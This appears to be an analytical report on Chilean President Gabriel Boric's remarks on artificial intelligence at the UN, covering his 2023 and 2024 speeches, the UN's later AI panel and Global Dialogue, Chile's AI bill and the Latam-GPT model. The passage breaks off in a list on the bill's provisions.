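# Gabriel Boric on artificial intelligence at the UN General Assembly, 2022–2025

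## Boric's five UN speeches and where AI appears in them

Gabriel Boric was President of Chile from March 2022 to March 2026. He spoke at all four annual general debates of the United Nations General Assembly during his term, and at the Summit of the Future, a special UN meeting in September 2024. He mentioned artificial intelligence in only two of these five speeches. In September 2023 he asked governments to agree on an ethical framework for new technologies. On 24 September 2024 he asked for audits and human checks on AI systems, and warned that cultures outside the dominant ones might otherwise disappear.

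Boric, a politician of the Chilean left, became known in the student protests of 2011 and won the presidency in December 2021, aged 35. In *El Presidente de la República Gabriel Boric Font interviene ante la Asamblea*, Boric (2023) spoke to the Assembly for a generation born after the coup of 11 September 1973, which began the dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet. A year later he told the Assembly he was a "young, Latin American and left-wing" president. He gave his last speech there as head of state on 23 September 2025, when he was preparing to hand over the office, according to LatinNews' *CHILE* (2025).

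### The two occasions and the kinds of record

The general debate is a series of prepared speeches rather than an actual debate. Each September, after the Secretary-General presents a report on the organization's work, presidents, prime ministers and ministers speak in turn. For 2025, the United Nations (2025) scheduled six days of speeches between 23 and 29 September. Leaders cover many subjects, and their speeches bind no one. A president who raises AI there is putting a position on the record and hoping that others take it up.

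The Summit of the Future took place on 22 and 23 September 2024. António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, told the meeting he had called it "because our world is heading off the rails". IISD's *Summary report, 22–23 September 2024* (2024) recounts that governments adopted the outcome document, the Pact for the Future, and its two annexes before two days of statements began. One annex, the Global Digital Compact, deals partly with AI. Boric spoke on the second day, too late for his speech to change the text.

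A leader's UN speech can exist in more than one version, and the versions do not always agree. A delegation can submit its own text, which the UN then posts, and UN staff produce a verbatim record of each meeting. According to the cover note on the Spanish record of the Summit session, the United Nations' *6a sesión plenaria* (2024), the record contains speeches given in Spanish word for word and all others in translation, and delegations may correct only the original-language texts. Boric spoke in Spanish, so the Spanish record is the one to rely on.

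The choice of source matters because the English versions of Boric's Summit speech contain errors. He opened by saying that the Secretary-General "invites us" to talk about the future, but in the English record, the United Nations' *6th plenary meeting* (2024), Boric invites the Secretary-General. The live interpretation was less accurate still. As transcribed in Digital Watch's *(Plenary segment & Closing) Summit of the Future* (2024), it stated that Chile "has always aimed to become a member of the Security Council", whereas Boric had said that Chile was not seeking a seat.

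Texts from delegations have a different weakness, which is that the speaker may depart from them. Chile's text for the 2024 general debate, the United Nations' *Ideas fuerza para la intervención de S.E. en el debate general* (2024), is headed, roughly, "key ideas for the President's speech". It looks like a working copy and misspells Guterres's name. The United Nations' English summary of the speech as given confirms that Boric delivered the core of the AI passage, including the call for audits and the warning about cultures. But in the last line of Chile's text, he hopes that the UN will become a renewed "energy" for improving human life, while the summary has a "renewed bright light for 2024". Either Boric or the interpreter changed the line.

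The texts for 2023 and 2025 come from the Chilean Presidency and are probably closer to what Boric said. In both, he responds to remarks other speakers had made that day or the day before, so neither can be a draft from weeks earlier.

### How much of the speeches concerned AI

Part of what Boric said in 2024 depends on how AI systems learn. Developers give a system many examples (text, images, past decisions) and adjust its internal numbers until its output fits the patterns in them, rather than writing out the rules it follows. Any imbalance in the examples tends to reappear in the output. A hiring tool trained on a firm's past choices will favour the sort of applicant the firm used to favour, and a language model trained on little text in Mapudungun, the language of Chile's Mapuche people, will probably handle it badly.

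| Date | Occasion | AI discussed? | Words on AI and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2022 | General debate | No | None on AI |
| 20 September 2023 | General debate | Yes | About 380 of 2,850 (13%) |
| 23 September 2024 | Summit of the Future | No | None in about 600 |
| 24 September 2024 | General debate | Yes | About 220 of 2,190 (10%) |
| 23 September 2025 | General debate | No | None |

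These are hand counts of the Spanish texts. For the 2024 general debate, the count uses the text Chile submitted, which may not match what Boric said word for word. If only paragraphs that name AI are counted, AI took up a larger share of the 2024 speech than of the 2023 speech. The 2023 passage is about technological change in general, with AI as the main case, and only three of its six paragraphs name AI. Those three come to about 190 words, or 7% of the speech. All three paragraphs of the 2024 passage name AI, so the slight drop in the overall counts is weak evidence that his interest declined. In the 2024 passage, Boric also moved from asking for a framework to naming particular controls.

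AI was not Boric's main subject in 2023 or 2024. In 2023 he set the Assembly three urgent tasks and listed technology last, after caring for democracy and the climate crisis. In 2024 he discussed AI between organized crime and the climate emergency, which he called the most important challenge facing his generation.

Boric did not mention AI in his 2025 speech, though he had twice called for international action on it. In *S.E. El Presidente de la República, Gabriel Boric Font, realiza intervención* (Boric, 2025), he discussed Gaza, Ukraine, lying in politics and the oceans, and nominated the former Chilean president Michelle Bachelet as the next Secretary-General. He could easily have raised AI, since the UN was now acting on it. According to the United Nations' *Amid Multiple Crises, Secretary-General Urges Leaders to Choose Cooperation over Chaos*, a report on the same day's debate, Guterres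 welcomed the Assembly's decision to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on governing it.

### The 2022 speech

Boric first addressed the general debate on 20 September 2022, six months into his term. On 4 September, about 62% of Chilean voters had rejected a new constitution that his government backed. The effort to replace the constitution, which dated from the Pinochet years, followed mass protests over the cost of living, pensions and inequality. A rise in Santiago metro fares had set off the protests in October 2019, and they spread across Chile. The political parties responded by offering to replace the constitution, and an elected convention wrote the new one.

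He told the Assembly this history and drew his themes from it. He said inequality lay behind the protests and was a problem well beyond Chile. He wanted Latin America to speak with a united voice and the countries of the global South, the poorer and middle-income states mostly outside Europe and North America, to do more together. He did not mention AI.

Other speakers did mention AI in 2022. Guterres, opening the day's proceedings, listed new technologies among the crises for which the world had no safeguards. In the United Nations' *4ª sesión plenaria* (2022), he warned that AI can threaten the integrity of information systems, the media and democracy, and that nothing like a global architecture exists to deal with it. He also attacked social media companies for a business model that makes money from outrage. A leader worried about democracy could therefore have raised AI that year.

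But few heads of government were thinking about AI in those terms. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass public, ten weeks after Boric spoke. The release is a likely reason he mentioned AI in his second speech but not his first, though he never explained the change.

### The Summit of the Future speech

On 23 September 2024, Boric was the first speaker in the afternoon session and had five minutes. He began by saying that most leaders found it hard enough to get a grip on the present, let alone the future, and that governing was getting harder every day. One reason he gave was an "undeniable democratization of information", which obliged governments to be far more open with citizens about how and why they made decisions.

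This is as near as he came to technology. The duty of transparency he described falls on governments, and he did not extend it to the companies or software through which people now get their information. (The next day he would ask for something comparable from algorithms.)

Boric turned to inequality and climate, then to the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets for poverty, health, education and the environment that UN members have promised to meet by 2030. He said that at the current pace the world would meet only 17% of them, and he repeated the figure for effect. He took it from Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had used it from the same rostrum the day before. He complained that leaders came to New York, recited "some sort of litany", held a bilateral meeting and showed no urgency about the promises they were breaking.

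His remedy was to change the institutions, beginning with the Security Council, where the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a resolution. Boric cited a recent American veto on Palestine and earlier Russian ones and, according to the United Nations record, said that these countries should not have a veto at all. He added that Chile did not want a seat for itself but demanded new rules, since it was 2024 and no longer 1945.

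This was among the most ambitious UN reforms he could have demanded, because the veto is part of the UN Charter, which can't be amended without the consent of the five states that hold the veto. He did not propose a way to overcome this obstacle. In the general debate the following day, he asked for something more attainable, a Council that included Brazil, India and at least one African country by the UN's eightieth birthday in 2025.

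Boric's speech ends mid-sentence, almost certainly because his time ran out and the microphone cut off automatically, as the chair had announced it would at the start of the session. He had just said that the new generations, to which he in some way belonged, were watching what the Assembly did. Digital Watch's transcript of the interpretation ends there, while the Spanish record continues with "Tengo…" ("I have…") before the chair thanks him for his statement. Three speeches later, Paraguay's president, Santiago Peña, also breaks off mid-sentence while setting out his country's reservations about the Pact.

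Boric might have used the lost time to talk about technology, but a limited search found no prepared text for the Summit speech that could confirm this. A sentence that starts with "I have" after a remark about young people could have continued in many ways. He had a passage on AI ready for the general debate a day later, which could mean that the subject was on his mind or that he was saving it for a longer speech. At his pace of roughly 120 words a minute, the passage would have taken nearly two of his five minutes at the Summit.

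Three of the five leaders who spoke directly after Boric mentioned AI within the same five-minute limit. President Irfaan Ali of Guyana, the next speaker, gave it two sentences. According to the United Nations record, he called it a possible "positive game changer for humankind" that could also widen the gap between countries unless they closed the digital divide, the difference between people who have working internet access and people who do not. Masoud Pezeshkian of Iran followed with a call for the global South to take an equal part in governing AI. Luis Abinader of the Dominican Republic wanted AI to be open to everyone and feared that it might become a tool of exploitation. All three expressed the worry about unequal power that Boric would raise in his speech the next day.

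## The 2023 speech: a call for a multilateral ethical framework

Boric called for an ethical framework near the end of his speech of 20 September 2023, as the last of three tasks he set for the Assembly. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, though neither can make binding rules for governments or companies.

### What Boric asked for

According to Boric, only the Industrial Revolution of the mid-eighteenth century compares with the present change in technology, which is drastically altering how people relate to one another, think, produce and work. He said nothing more about work, including lost jobs, retraining or software that manages employees, and he proposed no labour policy. The omission is surprising given his comparison. In Britain, wages lagged behind output for decades during the Industrial Revolution, and workers gained a larger share only later,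 partly through factory laws and trade unions.

Boric's one concrete example was a mother in a Spanish town who had reported some youths for using AI to undress their female classmates. He said they had damaged the girls' honour and their right to be a person, to have integrity and to have privacy. He did not name the town, but the details fit Almendralejo, in the south-western region of Extremadura, where the story had broken days earlier. Pupils there had used an app to generate nude images from ordinary photographs of about 20 girls, and had shared the results on WhatsApp. In 2024 a youth court in Badajoz sentenced 15 minors to a year's probation for making child abuse images and for offences against the girls' moral integrity, and ordered them to take classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

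The case only partly supports Boric's argument. Spain could punish the pupils under its existing criminal law, without an international agreement. But the judgment did not apply to the people who made the app, and one country's courts will struggle to stop a business that sells online from another country. That would have been a good argument for acting across borders, but Boric didn't make it.

Boric said that every great technological change has been an opportunity to build fairer societies, but that "if we do it badly" it can become a source of new injustice. He concluded that everyone had a duty to build multilateral consensus on an ethical framework. This is a reason to govern technology, but it does not explain why governments must do it together. Boric came closest to explaining that at the end of the speech, when he said that not even the most powerful country could face today's challenges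 alone. His examples were migration, the climate crisis and pandemics, which have no borders, but he did not include AI, which would also have fitted.

The framework was meant to bring human rights into research and innovation, so that they would apply during a system's design as well as its use. It was also meant to protect the freedom and dignity of "persons and peoples" and take account of the needs of sustainable development. The word "peoples" matters because it extends this protection to groups, and a year later Boric spoke about what AI might do to whole cultures.

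He also set conditions for technology itself. It should:

- unite people and not divide them;
- empower society as a whole;
- confront disinformation;
- support the most vulnerable above all;
- avoid deepening inequality, whether between countries or within them.

Boric did not say how to measure any of these conditions, so nobody could use the list to approve or reject a particular system. The conditions can also conflict. If a poor country's health service rents a foreign AI model to read X-rays, the model may help the most vulnerable patients but make the country more dependent on a richer one.

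Boric did not name a treaty, an institution or a deadline, or mention that governments already had ethical principles for AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile, had adopted a set in 2019. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a recommendation that covers human rights, dignity and sustainability. Much of the content he wanted therefore already existed, but there was no way to make anyone follow it.

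### Chile as a model for the region

Boric also told the Assembly, "with humility, but also with pride", that Chile was in a position to become a Latin American reference point for AI. He offered little evidence, and his example of Chile's preparation was the Congreso del Futuro, a yearly public forum on science and society that has close ties to the Chilean Senate but no power to regulate.

Chile has a better claim to lead the region in AI capacity than in the rights-based governance Boric was asking for. It came first in the 2025 edition of the Latin American AI Index, which compares 19 countries on more than a hundred indicators in areas such as infrastructure, talent and research. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) compiles the index, which is a reason for some caution. A second index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, scores countries on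 AI and democratic values. Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a position paper by Latin American civil society groups and universities, gives that index's latest scores as 10 for Uruguay, 9 for Argentina, 8.5 for Colombia, and 8 for Chile, Brazil and Peru. The region receives only 1.12% of the world's investment in AI.

His government did try to lead diplomatically. In October 2023, about a month after the speech, Chile hosted ministers and officials from across the region in Santiago to discuss AI ethics. Aisén Etcheverry, Boric's science minister, said the aim was "a common voice" on AI, according to La Región Hoy. She wanted the countries to coordinate how to represent Latin America in talks at the OECD, the UN and UNESCO, "hopefully from Chile". The meeting produced the Santiago Declaration, and similar meetings followed in Montevideo in 2024 and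 Santo Domingo in 2026. This is the clearest case of Chile acting on the 2023 speech, although planning for the meeting must have started before Boric gave it.

### What the UN built

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI within ten months of the speech, both without a vote. Like nearly all Assembly resolutions, they are recommendations. The March 2024 resolution, proposed by the United States, covers safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The July resolution, proposed by China, is about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both are close to what Boric had asked for, but they should not be credited to him, because Guterres and many governments were making similar calls in 2023.

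The next step was the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, annexed to the Pact for the Future. The Pact is an Assembly resolution in which governments committed themselves to 56 actions on subjects from poverty to digital cooperation (UN General Assembly, *El Pacto para el Futuro*, 2024). In the Compact, they promised two new bodies for AI, one to assess the evidence and one to hold discussions.

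It took another eleven months to agree on how these would work. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly settled the terms in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. According to the United Nations text of his remarks, Guterres thanked them both and said the discussions should help build AI "grounded in international law, human rights and effective oversight", a goal consistent with Boric's 2023 speech.

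The United Nations selected the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel. The members' three-year terms began on 12 February 2026, and they presented a preliminary report that July.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarize some of the panel's findings that bear on Boric's fear that technology would widen the gap between countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel traced the divide to differences in countries' ability to influence how AI develops, as well as their access to it. It also found that the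 length of software task AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. But the co-chairs declined to recommend any policies, saying that doing so would politicize the evidence.

The UN General Assembly (2025) decided that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance would start with an informal launch in New York in September 2025, the same week as Boric's last speech. Full sessions would follow in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, each with government speeches, a presentation of the panel's report and thematic discussions. The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and hold open discussions. The mandate does not include negotiating a treaty.

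The Geneva session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Three sources give quite different attendance figures, though by any of them a large part of the UN's membership came. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 people from over 100 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 from more than 170. Other large AI events ran in Geneva that week, which may explain some of the difference.

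More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments asked first for the means to build and use AI, whereas Boric had asked mainly for ethical limits and mentioned development only briefly.

The co-chairs ended by summarizing the points on which they saw views converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights (with children singled out for protection), and the need to cooperate because no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Boric had said almost exactly the same as the last point about migration and the climate. None of the four creates an obligation. The panel has a three-year term,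 while the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027.

### Chile's part, under Boric and Kast

Chile was not prominent in this process. Costa Rica led negotiations on the resolution, El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue, and Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that includes Chile. The co-chairs chose a minister and a non-governmental expert to lead discussion of each of the four themes. The ministers came from Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago, Costa Rica and Spain, according to the co-chairs' letter of 8 June, published by the United Nations (2026). A limited search did not establish whether any of the panel's 40 members is Chilean or how Chile voted on appointing them, and found no Chilean government statement from Geneva.

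Chilean organizations did take part. CENIA and ONG Amaranta, a Chilean feminist group, endorsed the Globethics paper. For the Dialogue, Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organization founded in Chile, prepared a statement on AI products that manipulate their users. Its *Intervention* (2026) argues that such designs exploit vulnerable people and also do collective harm, including to democracy.

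Boric had left office by the time his successor, the conservative José Antonio Kast, gave his first speech to the Assembly on 22 September 2026. Cooperativa's *Líderes mundiales piden a la ONU regular avance de la IA* (2026) reports that several leaders at that session asked for measures to regulate AI. In a passage that La Prensa Austral's *Magallanes, IA y llamados a la inversión* (2026) quotes, Kast called AI an ethical challenge and a geopolitical question, and said Chile rejected the "false dilemma" between innovation and responsibility. He said AI could add 10% or 20% to the Chilean economy. He wanted a "responsible pace", meaning that a country should advance as fast as it can manage the advance, with rigorous evaluation and "regulation that enables" rather than prohibits.

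Some of this sounds like Boric, who had also said that societies must advance, but responsibly. They differ mainly on who should act. Boric wanted governments to agree on a framework together. In the passage La Prensa Austral quotes, Kast describes a Chilean policy of investing in talent, computing and energy, and asks nothing of the UN. He was scathing about the organization in general, saying it had not measured up to the times and should cut its bureaucracy and suspend non-priority agendas. El Mostrador's *Kast proclama que “Chile está de vuelta” y hace guiño a Trump* (2026) presents this criticism as in tune with Donald Trump's.

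Chile had also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alternative focused on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It became one of ten new partners in June 2026, three months after Kast took office. The founding declaration is not binding either, but it reflects a different idea of cooperation, in which the United States brings together a group of countries to secure their supplies and promote growth.

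### Should the UN govern AI at all?

On 24 September 2025, the day after Boric's last speech, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. This was a sharp change for the country that had proposed the first AI resolution eighteen months earlier.

In February 2026 the United States went further and asked for a recorded vote on appointing the Scientific Panel. It objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United Nations account of the meeting records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote. The vote ended the consensus that Boric had asked for and that had held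 for the earlier resolutions.

The American position has a reasonable argument behind it, but it is an argument against a world regulator, which the UN hasn't created. If the whole world adopts one bad rule, everyone suffers from it, while countries with different rules can compare results. A slow global body might also delay useful technology, which would hurt poor countries as well as rich ones. These concerns apply poorly to a panel that reviews research and won't even recommend policies.

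Doubts about whether the UN's approach can work are harder to answer. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) support a stronger process but conclude that the UN lacks the authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They argue that many of the harms discussed were already well documented, so another forum for describing them adds little. They also found that participants seldom identified who was responsible for a harm, and that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the agenda.

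Diplomacy has also been slow relative to AI development. Nearly three years passed between Boric's speech and the first session in Geneva. If the panel's doubling rate held throughout, the length of task that AI agents could handle doubled five to eight times while governments were setting up a forum for discussion.

Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside the Dialogue or on its edge. It sent an official, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty, but no senior political figure. China is setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed up. Tanner and colleagues summarize a discussion in which policy experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific issues. Some were more hopeful and saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance.

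That is essentially the reply from smaller and poorer states. Boric gave the basic reason in his 2023 speech, when he said of Ukraine, not AI, that countries like Chile have only international law to defend themselves. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, applied the same thinking to AI in Geneva. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it warned that developing countries risk depending on foreign systems, including ones trained on their own national data, and said that a "handful of large economies" cannot decide the rules alone. After the American objection in February, Uruguay told the Assembly on behalf of the Group of 77 that it regretted the call for a vote. According to Newsday, Guterres defended the panel in similar terms, as a way for all states to take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological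 capacity.

This reply shows why small states want a UN process, but it gives less reason to think the process will restrain anyone. Small states also do not all agree, as Paraguay showed when it voted with Washington despite belonging to the Group of 77.

The civil society paper for Geneva goes much further than the governments did. Globethics drew on 30 organizations from ten countries and others that work across the region, using a survey, an online seminar and a meeting in June 2026. The signatories want a binding international instrument, with a monitoring body and regular reports from states. No country could use it as a reason to lower its existing protections. They would ban some uses, including lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring, mass biometric surveillance and predictive policing based on profiling. They also ask for a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights.

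The paper also covers work and sexual images like those from Almendralejo, two subjects that Boric raised and dropped. The signatories point out that Latin Americans label data and moderate content for AI companies, often in precarious conditions and without psychological support when the material is disturbing. They ask for labour rights throughout the production chain and human supervision of systems that affect employment. For sexual images, they want clear prohibitions, safety obligations for developers and platforms, and accessible ways for victims to complain and obtain redress.

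Only 18 organizations, none of them governments, endorsed the final text, so a new global treaty on these lines looks remote. The signatories also make the more practical proposal that states ratify the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights. It is open to countries outside Europe, and those that ratify it take on legal obligations without waiting for the rest of the UN. It would bind the United States and China, which together hold about 90% of the computing power the panel counted, only if they ratified it too.

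## The 2024 speech: audits, traceability and the loss of cultures

In the general debate of 24 September 2024, Boric added the "digital revolution" to his list of problems that no country can face alone. He also said governments should demand traceable algorithms, audits of data, and human intervention to correct mistakes. These are real methods with known limits. His prediction that cultures could otherwise face "digital extermination" within a few years has much weaker support.

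### Boric's argument

In the text Chile submitted, Boric begins with the prejudices and stereotypes that AI applications pick up from their training data. He argues that companies will not correct these themselves, since history shows that self-regulation fails. He says the international community must therefore protect the weakest, who are being left out of a "new world in formation". Without the three controls, he argues, non-hegemonic cultures could be lost, and with them part of humanity's diversity. According to the United Nations summary, he also made the points about bias and self-regulation aloud.

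The steps in Boric's argument do not follow from one another very well. Stereotypes come from what the data contain about a group, while a system that cannot answer in a group's language usually has too little data in that language, and removing prejudiced text does not add any. "Extermination" also suggests deliberate destruction of a culture, but Boric describes neglect.

He also never defined "non-hegemonic". The term clearly covers Mapuche culture. It might also cover Chilean culture as a whole, if the comparison is with the United States, but that would require a quite different remedy.

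Other leaders shared Boric's worry that day. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations* recounts that Lula criticized an "oligopoly of knowledge" and wanted AI to reflect the diversity of developing countries. Colombia called for public control of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024). Governments had just promised "robust human oversight" of AI in the Global Digital Compact. Boric added a specific request for traceability and data audits.

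### How the three tools work

Recipients fail to collect about 1% of the monthly payments from Chile's social security institute, the Instituto de Previsión Social, and these payments may then expire. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Gobierno publica circular que fomenta uso responsable de herramientas de inteligencia artificial* (2023), the institute responded by using predictive algorithms that draw on past behaviour.

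Suppose it used such a system to decide whom to telephone first. The figures here are invented. In one month, 1,000 people will miss a payment, 900 in cities and 100 in rural areas, many of the latter Mapuche. The system identifies 720 of the city residents and 40 of the rural ones. That is 76% of all cases, but the rate is 80% in cities and only 40% in rural areas.

Traceability would let an outside investigator work out why one rural pensioner never got a call. The institute would have to keep the model version, the data it held on her, her score and that day's cut-off. The investigator could then rerun her case and might discover that her payment history was missing because her local office kept paper records. But good records do not make a ranking fair, and if the model is a large neural network, the investigator may reproduce her score exactly and still be unable to explain it to her.

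A data audit would examine the examples the system learned from. It might find that rural people make up 10% of recipients but only 2% of the examples, or that offices recorded missed payments differently. Auditors cannot count a group that nobody recorded, so checking for bias against Mapuche pensioners requires data on ethnicity, which is sensitive. A system trained on balanced data can still produce unbalanced results. Finding the gap between 80% and 40% requires testing the system's output for each group, which Boric did not ask for.

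Corrective human intervention would let staff add the pensioner to the call list or switch the system off. This works only for cases that somebody notices, and nobody may notice a person the ranking leaves out. Staff also tend to accept what a computer proposes. From 2014, Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job-centre clerks could overrule it but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. In 2022, Ben Green, an American researcher, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require.

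All three tools are harder to apply to a chatbot that answers in Mapudungun. Nobody can reliably trace a sentence back to the documents that produced it. Mapudungun has several competing spelling systems, so an audit that searches for only one will undercount the available text. Correcting the answers requires fluent speakers, and a foreign company may not employ any. The tools are better suited to an office's decisions about identifiable people than to the gradual cultural change Boric feared.

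### Exclusion, distortion and disappearance

AI could exclude a culture by working badly in its language. It could also distort a culture by misrepresenting it or drawing its members towards a dominant one, or help it disappear. Boric did not distinguish between these risks, but the evidence for them differs a lot.

Exclusion is well documented. For *Global PIQA* (2025), Tyler Chang and colleagues had 335 researchers from 65 countries write questions by hand in 116 language varieties. The questions test everyday physical knowledge, and more than half of those in the main set refer to local foods, customs or other cultural details. The best models did well on average, but their accuracy was as much as 37 percentage points lower in languages with little digital text. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and a 37-point gap is most of the difference between guessing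 and a perfect score. The problem is probably worse than the test shows, because the test covers only languages in which a researcher was available to write. However, models have improved since 2025, and some of the gaps have probably narrowed.

An experiment also found evidence of distortion. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. Half of each group received autocomplete suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made the Indian and American participants' writing more alike, mainly because the Indians moved towards American styles. The Indian participants kept 25% of the suggestions, compared with 19% for the Americans, but had to edit them more often, so they saved less time. This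 was one short experiment in English, and it cannot show whether people's writing changes permanently.

Distorted text can also end up in AI training data and lead to more distortion. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, found that people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of its content, often with machine translation. He asked for the site to be closed, partly because AI models trained on Wikipedia would reproduce its errors. When a small language has little text online, a few careless contributors can spoil much of it.

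The evidence for disappearance is much weaker. Languages were disappearing long before chatbots existed. Cristina Calderón, the last native speaker of Yaghan, a language of Chile's far south, died in February 2022, a month before Boric took office. That year Lindell Bromham and colleagues published a study of 6,511 languages, which linked endangerment to denser roads and more years of schooling, among other factors. They estimated that the rate of loss could triple within 40 years. Even that forecast covers decades, whereas Boric spoke of a few years.

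AI could plausibly add to the pressure. If schools, employers and public offices rely on assistants that work well only in Spanish, a Mapuche family would have one more reason to raise its children in Spanish. But this effect would be hard to separate from the effects of television, migration and school, and there is no documented case of AI causing a culture to disappear. Boric had good grounds to warn of exclusion and distortion, though the "extermination" he predicted remains speculation.

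### Latam-GPT

Chile responded by helping to build Latam-GPT, a language model for the region. CENIA, the national AI centre, coordinated the project with more than 30 institutions across Latin America, and Boric's government launched the model in February 2026, a month before he left office. The developers gathered more than eight terabytes of text, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese, from sources including libraries and universities. They made the model open so that others can adapt it. The press reported a budget of about half a million dollars, which is tiny by the industry's standards.

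Latam-GPT addresses the broader meaning of "non-hegemonic". A model trained on more Chilean history or Peruvian law should make fewer mistakes about them, although a limited search found no independent test of whether Latam-GPT does better than its rivals on these subjects. It builds on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, so it probably inherits some of the tendencies Boric complained about.

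It does much less for the Mapuche. Its developers planned to add Indigenous languages later, and CENIA has worked on a translator for Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island. Spanish is the dominant language in Chile, so a regional model that works mainly in Spanish could repeat, on a smaller scale, the exclusion Boric blamed on global models. Collecting more data is also difficult because some Indigenous groups do not want outsiders to do it. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built its own speech recognition system and kept control of the recordings.

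### Can companies regulate themselves?

Boric dismissed self-regulation with a rhetorical question and one sentence about history. He returned to the theme in January 2025, at an event where he also presented a phone without internet access. According to La Nación's *Boric cuestionó la hiperconectividad y presenta su "nuevo" celular sin internet*, he said democracies urgently needed to set clear limits on technology.

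The history is more mixed than he allowed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators created their own inspection body, which many experts credit with making the plants safer. But Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other firms. Enforcement probably explains much of the difference. Nuclear operators had a federal regulator watching them and insurers who cared about the results, while chemical companies that broke their promises risked very little.

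The best argument for voluntary commitments on AI is that companies understand their own systems and can act faster than parliaments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by February 2025 they would publish plans for managing severe risks, and most did. Chile's government introduced its AI bill the same month, and it still has not become law. But the Seoul promises covered dangers such as help with building weapons, so even full compliance would do little to reduce stereotypes or protect small languages.

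Companies' compliance with other promises has been patchy. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used public information to score 16 companies on their commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders cannot rely on that.

Training data, the subject of Boric's audits, is among the areas where companies disclose least. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, gave developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the companies and the questions between editions, so the drop partly reflects a harder test. Still, few developers give outsiders enough information to audit their data. Boric was wrong that self-regulation never works, but voluntary disclosure of training data has not delivered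 what he wanted.

The Global Digital Compact relies partly on the goodwill of technology companies. According to Just Security, it calls on them to build safeguards into AI model training and to label AI-generated content. Governments adopted the compact two days before Boric asked the Assembly whether it would trust companies to regulate themselves.

### Chile's AI bill

Boric did not mention in his speech that his own AI bill was before Congress. He had sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024 with an official message, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024). *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), an analysis of the bill's design, notes that Congress later merged it with an earlier bill. Chile also has a National AI Policy, first issued in 2021 and updated in January 2025 (Diario Oficial,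 2025). The policy sets the government's direction, while the bill would create obligations and fines.

The bill follows the European Union's approach, in which obligations grow with the harm a system could do. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) describes four levels of risk. The bill would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, live biometric recognition in public places. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order would face strict limits.

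All three of Boric's tools have some counterpart in it:

- **Human intervention** has the clearest one, since human oversight is among the guiding principles listed in CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), slides published by the Santiago Chamber of Commerce.
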